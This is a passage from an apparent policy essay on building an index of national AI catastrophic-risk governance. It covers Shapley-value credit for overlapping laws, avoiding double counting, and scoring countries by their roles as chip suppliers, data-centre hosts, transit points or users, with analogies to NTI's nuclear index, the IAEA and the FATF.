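The last row is lower than the sum because each law reduces only the risk that the others leave. For P, 46 per cent of the risk remains (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.94). If P accounts for 60 per cent of frontier activity, Q for 30 and R for 10, the laws together remove about 47 per cent of the world's risk.

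The dispute over research and testing, which no court has settled, makes a difference of up to 21 points to Q's total. If the EU's law does not cover internal models at all, its reach over Q falls to zero and Q's total drops to 30 per cent. If the law covers them as fully as it covers P's products, the total rises to 51 per cent.

The table's main weakness is that nobody has measured rule strength. A governance score can't substitute for rule strength because it doesn't measure how much risk a law removes. Reach is somewhat easier to estimate, because researchers can look up where a developer sells its models, whether it signed the relevant code and whether the regulator has ever acted. An index could start with the reach figures alone, so readers could see which governments have leverage over which developers.

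### Dividing the credit

Calculating the world figure requires only the bottom row of the table. Ranking countries also requires deciding how much credit each government deserves for the reduction, and P's column shows why this is awkward. If P starts with 100 points of risk and South Korea is left out, P's home law removes 30 per cent, leaving 70 points. The EU's law then removes 30 per cent of those 70, or 21 points, leaving 49. Together the two laws remove 51 points.

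In the other order, the EU's law gets 30 points and the home law 21. Since neither order is more correct, one can average them, which gives each law 25.5 points and keeps the total at 51. This average is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing the gains from cooperation. Each contributor's Shapley value is the mean of what it adds on arrival, taken over every order in which the contributors could arrive.

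| Way of giving credit | Home law | Foreign law | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| What each would remove alone | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| What each adds to the other | 21 | 21 | 42 |
| Home law first | 30 | 21 | 51 |
| Equal split (Shapley value) | 25.5 | 25.5 | 51 |
| Only the stricter law | 30 for one of them | 0 for the other | 30 |

The two laws overlap by 9 points of risk, which either law would remove without the other. Crediting each law with all the risk it would remove alone counts those points twice, while crediting each only with what it adds to the other leaves them out. The second, lower figure is still the right one for a government considering repeal, because it is the risk reduction the world would lose if that law were repealed and the other stayed.

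Crediting only the stricter law is simple, and index builders could do it without estimating any percentages. But it works badly in this example, because the two laws are equally strict. The choice between them is arbitrary, and 21 points of real protection go uncounted. The method would also give a government no credit for a law only slightly weaker than the other. The Shapley value still gives sensible results when the laws differ. If the home law removed 10 per cent and the foreign law 40, the total would be 46 points, with 8 assigned to the home law and 38 to the foreign one.

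Everything so far assumes that the laws work independently, but often they won't. If both require the same safety framework, the developer writes it once and the second law adds nothing. The total is then 30 points, or 15 each, so crediting only one law would get the total right but not the split. OpenAI's finding that the three state laws share a core suggests that they overlap heavily. If one law dealt only with theft and the other only with misuse, they wouldn't overlap and the total would be 60. Laws can also strengthen each other, as when Illinois sends an auditor to check the framework that California made the developer publish. An index should therefore show two totals, one that treats the laws as identical and one that treats them as independent.

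### How the same protection gets counted twice

Besides counting overlapping laws twice, an index could double count by scoring the EU's 27 member states separately and crediting each with the same 25.5 points. The AI Office enforces the rules on general-purpose models for the whole EU, so the EU should have a single row. If the index has to rank member states, it should divide the credit among them.

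American states raise a subtler version of the same difficulty. Suppose that California, New York and Illinois pass identical laws, each of which would remove the same 30 per cent of P's risk, and the EU's law works independently of them. The total is still 51 points. If the Shapley calculation treats the three states as separate contributors, the EU's credit falls from 25.5 to 23.25, because at least one state now comes before the EU in more of the orderings that the calculation averages over. The American total rises to 27.75, although New York and Illinois have made no developer safer. To prevent this, the index can first divide the credit between the United States and the EU, then split the American 25.5 points equally among the states, giving each 8.5.

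The third source is the American governance score. If American developers behave more safely because of EU law, researchers who rate American practice may give the United States a higher score for it. The EU also gets credit for the same improvement in its own row. A governance score should record only what a country's own laws and institutions require, and the effects of foreign law belong in a separate column for legal reach.

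That column can change a country's position a great deal. If the EU earned 25.5 points of credit on every American developer, and those developers accounted for 72 per cent of frontier activity, its law would have removed about 18 per cent of the world's original risk. With a frontier share of 3 per cent and a governance gap of 40, its own risk contribution would be only 1.2. The credit shouldn't be subtracted from that contribution to make it negative, because European developers with poor safeguards are still dangerous even if the law makes American developers much safer.

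Some will object that the column rewards size. If Uruguay copied the EU AI Act word for word, its governance score should rise as much as the EU's did, but the law's reach would be close to zero because a frontier developer could give up its Uruguayan customers and lose almost no revenue. That low figure would accurately describe the power of Uruguay's legislators, though it would be unfair to judge them by it.

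## How should states with no frontier developers be scored?

If an index multiplies each country's governance gap by its frontier share, a country with no share adds zero to the risk score, however large its gap. For example, if the index counts frontier activity by the developer's home country, Taiwan adds nothing, although a Taiwanese company makes almost every leading AI chip. If Taiwan stopped checking who buys the chips and its governance gap rose from 10 to 90, its contribution would still be zero.

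A score of zero is right for some risks, such as losing control of a frontier model during training, which can't happen in a country where nobody trains one. But a country without a frontier developer can still supply chips, host data centres, fail to stop smugglers or leave its hospitals open to attack. The formula gives it zero whether its government is careful or careless about these things.

It is better to leave countries with no frontier developers at zero in the world figure and score their conduct separately. Giving every country a minimum share would assign weight to activity that doesn't exist. If 180 countries each got 0.1 per cent, they would together hold 18 per cent, well above China's share of the world's chips, yet each country's contribution would still be too small to notice.

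Nearly every country lacks a frontier developer, since Poleg finds almost all frontier training compute in the United States and China. Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan, Malaysia and the Gulf states appear to have none as of December 2026. South Korea probably comes closest to having one. Compute totals could still miss a developer that got near the frontier with little compute.

### Zero, full marks or "not applicable"

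An index could publish unweighted governance scores for countries with no frontier developers, like Uruguay. Scorers would still have to decide how to grade these countries on the many catastrophic-risk questions that concern frontier developers, such as whether the law requires outside tests of a new model.

Suppose questions about developers make up 60 per cent of the score, and other matters, such as export controls and emergency planning, the remaining 40 per cent. A country with no developers and no law on them scores 50 out of 100 on the other matters.

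| Marks on the developer questions | Score now | Score after a 10-point gain on other matters | Score if a developer arrives and the laws stay the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 20 | 24 | 20 |
| Full marks | 80 | 84 | 20 |
| Not applicable | 50 | 60 | 20 |

Giving zero for a missing law treats a state with no frontier developers like any other. Its one merit is that a government that legislates before a developer arrives gets credit, which it wouldn't under the other two methods. But it also gives Uruguay a reason to write detailed rules for companies it doesn't have, and makes the country look more dangerous than it is.

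The argument for giving these states full marks is that a country can't fail to regulate something it doesn't have. But a country with no relevant laws would then score 80, which could put it above one that regulates its developers fairly well. Its score would fall by 60 points when its first developer arrived.

Marking questions "not applicable" raises the weight of the remaining questions from 40 to 100 per cent, so an emergency plan would count two and a half times as much in Uruguay as in the United States. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) found a similar flaw in its own dashboard on the rule of law for business. If a country was missing from a survey of corruption, accountability counted for less in its final score than in other countries' scores. The Chamber now fixes the weight of each broad topic, so a gap in one data source no longer changes the balance between topics. This works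 only if every topic still has some data, so it fails when a whole topic is irrelevant to a country.

A separate ranking avoids the problem. The index builder chooses questions that suit these countries, instead of scoring them on whatever is left over.

### How NTI ranks countries without nuclear material

NTI's nuclear security index has separated countries in this way since 2012. The 2026 edition ranks the 22 countries with at least 1 kilogram of weapons-usable nuclear material on how well they secure it. A second ranking covers 154 countries and areas with less or none. A third covers 48 with reactors or other facilities that saboteurs could attack, and overlaps with the other two.

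Countries without material are in the index because traffickers could use them as safe havens, staging grounds or transit routes. NTI scores them on three of its five categories: global norms, such as treaties; domestic commitments and capacity; and the risk environment, which includes corruption and armed conflict. In 2023 NTI weighted these at 45, 30 and 25 per cent. The 2026 edition uses the same three categories.

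The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) uses a separate questionnaire for countries without nuclear material, rather than marking two of its five categories "not applicable". In the 2023 ranking of countries with material, the three shared categories had weights of 19, 19 and 16 per cent. Dropping the other two and scaling these up would have given 35, 35 and 30 per cent. NTI instead gave global norms more weight and removed questions that suit only countries with material, such as whether they publish the size of their civilian stocks. This left 29 questions, compared with 74 for countries with material. NTI also scales the results within each group, so a score of 80 in one ranking doesn't mean the same as 80 in the other.

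The separate ranking shows progress that a multiplied score would hide. NTI's *Build an Inclusive Narrative about the Importance of Nuclear Security* reports that the median score of countries in the Global South without such material rose by 3.5 points between 2020 and 2023. This was the second-largest rise the index had recorded among countries without material. However, signing a treaty is easier than policing a border, so a heavy weight on global norms lets a country climb the ranking without doing much at home.

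There are also fewer AI treaties for states to sign. The best known, the Council of Europe's 2024 convention, mainly concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law. If an AI index copied NTI's weight of 45 per cent, almost half of a state's score would depend on a category with little in it.

NTI's entry threshold is well below the amount of material needed for a bomb, which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) puts at about 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. An AI index should likewise set its threshold below the frontier, as the one-year cut-off for developers does. NTI's threshold is less precise than it looks, though, because NTI relies on public information and may count some countries as having no material when they hold small amounts in several places that together exceed a kilogram.

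Countries can also change lists. The ten countries that gave up their stocks moved to the second ranking, and Jordan and the United Arab Emirates joined the sabotage ranking after they built nuclear facilities. An AI index would need to handle similar moves without presenting them as a sudden change in the quality of a country's laws.

### Sorting countries by role

Taiwan and Barbados both lack frontier developers, but their governments can do very different things about AI risk. Sorting such countries by role, instead of grouping them together, lets the index score each government on something it controls. The marks below are suggestions.

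| Role | Question | 0 points | 50 points | 100 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier of chips or chipmaking tools | Does the government check who receives them? | No checks | A licence before export | A licence, and checks on the buyer after delivery |
| Host of foreign data centres | Must data centres identify their customers? | No duty | The paying customer | The customer and its real owners, with reports of very large training runs |
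| Transit point for controlled chips | Does the law cover chips that pass through? | No | Exports only | Exports and transit, with regular inspections |
| User of AI | Has the government prepared for an AI-assisted attack? | No plan | A written plan | A plan that it has tested in a recent exercise |

A country can have several roles. Malaysia hosts data centres and is also a transit point, so it should answer both sets of questions. Averaging the results into one score would hide which part needs work.

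### Suppliers

AI chip production depends on companies in very few countries. TSMC in Taiwan makes the logic, which does the calculations, and SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea make most of the fast memory beside it. The Dutch company ASML and several Japanese companies make machines that chip factories need. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* tracks logic, memory and packaging separately, because a count of finished chips doesn't show which one is limiting production.

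A supplier's decisions can strongly affect frontier AI in other countries. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Without foreign memory, that figure could fall to about 1 per cent by 2028. South Korea's rules on memory exports could therefore greatly affect how much AI China can build, but a measure based on developers gives South Korea no weight for those rules.

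It's less clear that strict export controls deserve a high score. A ban on sales to a rival can slow AI development there without making any model safer, and governments often impose such bans for military or commercial reasons. An index that gave the most points for the toughest controls on China would partly measure how closely a state follows American policy. A fairer index would score whether a supplier knows where its products end up and can stop deliveries to a dangerous user in any country.

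Trade figures are an unreliable way to decide which countries count as suppliers. A Nikkei Asia analysis published by the news site KrASIA found that, measured by where shipments came from, the Netherlands and Japan were China's main foreign sources of chipmaking machines in 2025. Singapore sent $5.7 billion worth and Malaysia $3.4 billion, while the United States sent about $2 billion. Yet American companies remained a vital source of advanced tools, probably in part because they ship some from factories in South-East Asia. The index should record both where the machines are shipped from and which country's companies make them.

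So few countries are important chip suppliers that ranking them would mean little, since one new regulation could move a country from last place to first. Written profiles would suit these countries better, like those in NTI's assessment of radioactive sources, which covers 176 countries and areas without scoring or ranking any of them.

### Hosts

Host states such as the United Arab Emirates have frontier compute on their territory but no frontier developers. An index that counts chips by location can include these states in its main ranking, but one that counts developers needs a separate list for them. NTI's ranking of countries with nuclear facilities is a similar list, since it includes countries whether or not they have weapons-usable material.

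The United States extended its chip export controls to the Emirates and Saudi Arabia in 2023. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, the researcher Lennart Heim pointed out that such controls don't stop companies from using chips remotely. The American rule of November 2026 is meant to close that loophole.

Fortune (2025) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives full of data, planning to build AI models on Nvidia chips in data centres there and take the models back to China. Malaysia's government said it was looking into the report. If the law had required data centres to identify large customers, the government would have been more likely to know already.

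A host state should get full marks only if data centres have to find out who owns their customers, because a customer's name may not reveal this. For example, the research organisation C4ADS (2026) examined Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025, and found a complicated ownership structure with ultimate owners who may have ties to China.

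States that host data centres also need to protect them physically. The 2026 edition of NTI's nuclear index considers how close armed conflict is to nuclear facilities, after attacks on plants including Barakah in the Emirates. An AI index could do the same for data centres that store frontier models. Where a site's security rules are secret, it could ask governments for the missing information and give low scores to those that refuse, as NTI does.

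### Transit points

Smugglers may have moved more than $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia, judging by the mismatch between Malaysian and Chinese trade records. Those chips would add nothing to Malaysia's frontier share, whether the index counted chips by location or developers by headquarters. The index would therefore omit a transit country's influence on risk, even if many chips passed through that country.

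Malaysia has tightened its rules under American pressure. In March 2025 its trade minister said the United States wanted it to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips entering the country (Fortune, 2025). WTO's *Malaysia #11044 (v.1)* (2026) records an export licence requirement for advanced AI chips under the Strategic Trade Act. The Act also controls goods in transit, but the requirement Malaysia reported is for exports, so the country would get at least 50 points on the question in the table.

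There is also some evidence of enforcement. OECD's *Malaysia Seizes $13M in Smuggled AI Chips at Kuala Lumpur Airport* (2026) reports that customs officers intercepted 72 servers declared as computer components and intended for re-export to another Asian country.

An index shouldn't simply award points for seizures, because a rise could mean better policing or more smuggling. Counts of exposed cases are also unreliable. C4ADS found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. Together they were worth about $13.4 million, only slightly more than the single seizure in Kuala Lumpur and less than 0.5% of the gap in the trade records. C4ADS thinks its findings almost certainly understate the problem. Counting exposed cases could also penalise countries with open trade records, where researchers can find smuggling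 more easily.

The gap between two countries' trade records is a better outcome measure, especially when tracked over several years. If Malaysia's new rules work, the gap should narrow. It could also narrow because smugglers move to Vietnam, so the index should cover the whole region.

The Pacific Forum argues that Washington should treat Malaysia not only as a smuggling risk but as a "compute neutral", a country whose choices about AI infrastructure will help decide whether export controls work. Malaysia has a large legitimate data-centre industry, and the Taipei Times describes rapid expansion there by Oracle and other American companies. Renting chips in those data centres is different from smuggling them to China, and Epoch AI excludes foreign cloud computing from its smuggling estimate. A score should count rentals under Malaysia's role as a host and smuggling under transit.

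### Countries that mainly use AI

Most countries have no important chip industry, large AI data centre or smuggling route. They can still support international rules and prepare for attacks and accidents involving foreign models.

Preparation mostly reduces harm to a country's own people, so scoring it measures exposure more than risk contribution. But some of the benefit crosses borders, as when a health ministry quickly detects an engineered pathogen and gives other countries more time to respond. To score preparation, an AI index could borrow from indices such as the AHS Index (2026), which rates countries on health security and lets readers change its weights.

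Such ratings don't reliably predict how well a country will cope. The 2019 Global Health Security Index ranked the United States first and the United Kingdom second, shortly before COVID-19 killed large numbers of people in both. Results from realistic exercises would be more convincing than a list of plans, but few governments publish those results.

Support for treaties is easier to observe. Modern Diplomacy's *Why the SDG Report 2026 Is the Most Urgent Wake-Up Call* (2026) describes a ranking of countries by their support for the United Nations system. Barbados came first for the second year in a row, and the United States came last for the third. A country with no frontier AI can therefore lead on international cooperation, which a combined score would hide.

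A country that generally supports the United Nations may not support AI rules, however, and the value of its signature depends on the treaty. If a treaty limited how companies train frontier models, American and Chinese participation would cover 82 per cent of the world's chips, and Barbados would add almost nothing. If it banned countries from sheltering developers who flee the rules elsewhere, each signature would leave those developers one fewer place to go. The index should give points for commitments that a country can carry out.

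### Countries that may enter later

The small quantities protocol in nuclear inspection shows how lighter checks can remain in place after the reason for them has gone. The IAEA inspects countries to check that they don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Since the 1970s it has offered this protocol to countries with little or no material, simplifying or suspending many of the usual checks. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the agency's board decided in 2005 that the original version was a weakness in the system and approved a stricter one.

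Saudi Arabia was seeking the original version that same year, when it was one of about 30 members of the nuclear non-proliferation treaty without an inspection agreement. PBS (2005) reported that most analysts and diplomats thought the deal would give inspectors at least some knowledge of the country's activities. A light regime can therefore bring in governments that might otherwise stay outside.

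In November 2018 Saudi Arabia announced that it had begun building its first research reactor. The Carnegie Endowment (2018) pointed out that the protocol still exempted the country from hosting inspections because it had very little nuclear material and few nuclear activities. The Washington Institute also complained that the arrangement left outsiders with little oversight.

Al Arabiya's *Saudi Arabia says it plans tougher IAEA checks on its nuclear activities* (2023) explains that the exemption would have ended automatically, but only once nuclear material was put into the reactor. Saudi Arabia decided to give up the protocol before then, and IAEA's *An agreement by Exchange of Letters with the Kingdom of Saudi Arabia* dates the change to 31 December 2024, six years after construction began. UNIDIR's *Harmonizing the minimum nuclear non-proliferation commitments of States in the Middle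 East* (2025) attributes the change to the country's plans for more nuclear energy.

The stricter version of the protocol has an earlier trigger. A country with a planned nuclear facility can't have the protocol, and one that decides to build a facility must tell the IAEA promptly. An AI index should also take plans into account. If the full questionnaire applied only once a developer had released a frontier model, governments would face questions about training and testing after the most important decisions had been made. A country could instead move to the full questionnaire when a company there gets permission to buy enough chips for a frontier training run, or when the government approves a large enough data centre.

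On that test, the Emirates and Saudi Arabia would already face the full questionnaire, because of the chips that G42 and HUMAIN have permission to buy. France and South Korea could follow if their large planned sites go ahead. Each country's weight for developer risk would stay at zero until one of its developers came within a year of the frontier. Many announced data centres will probably never open, but a false alarm would only mean that a government answers some questions early.

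The protocol also offers a better label than zero or full marks for countries that provide too little information. In 2024 the IAEA drew conclusions about 175 of the 190 states where it applied safeguards, but none about the other 15, all of which still had the original protocol. An AI index could similarly publish "no conclusion" for a host state that doesn't disclose basic facts about its data centres. The label may encourage change. In the year to June 2025, the IAEA recorded that Cyprus, Mongolia, Oman, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, and Zambia moved to the stricter version, though nobody has shown that the label prompted them to.

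### Choosing whom to review

Researchers can't examine 190 countries equally closely. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, faces the same limit. It puts countries with serious weaknesses on a public "grey list" and works with them on reforms.

In October 2024 the FATF announced new criteria to relieve pressure on the poorest countries (FATF, 2024). A country that meets the criteria for referral because of its weaknesses now gets priority for active review if it is also a FATF member, a high-income country by the World Bank's definition with more than two banks, or a country with financial assets above $10 billion. The least developed countries don't get priority unless the FATF agrees that one poses a significant risk, and those under review may get two years to make progress first. The FATF expected the changes to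 cut the number of low-capacity countries on its lists by as much as half.

Under these rules, size affects only which countries get attention, not how their laws are judged, and the exception allows the FATF to pursue a small country that poses a large risk. An AI index needs a similar exception for transit points such as Malaysia, whose place in the chip trade matters more than its number of developers. The exception should depend on published evidence, because governments can nominate countries for political reasons. Pakistan went on the FATF's grey list in 2018 after a request from the United States.

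An AI index could set its size test at 10,000 of the idealised chips from the first section in a single data centre, enough for a training run of 10^26 operations. That is roughly 0.05 per cent of the computing power that chipmakers had sold by the end of 2025, so many countries where nobody intends to train a frontier model would pass the test. The index should use it only to decide which countries answer the detailed questions for hosts, and would have to lower the number of chips as training becomes more efficient.

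Countries below the line could answer a short questionnaire every two or three years. Tom Keatinge of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British think tank, argued in RUSI's *FATF Unveils New ‘Gray List’ Criteria, Easing Pressure on Poorer Countries* (2024) that the FATF's changes should come with higher standards for the large financial centres that still help dirty money move around the world. Likewise, the time an AI index saves on countries like Barbados can go into checking the American and Chinese scores.
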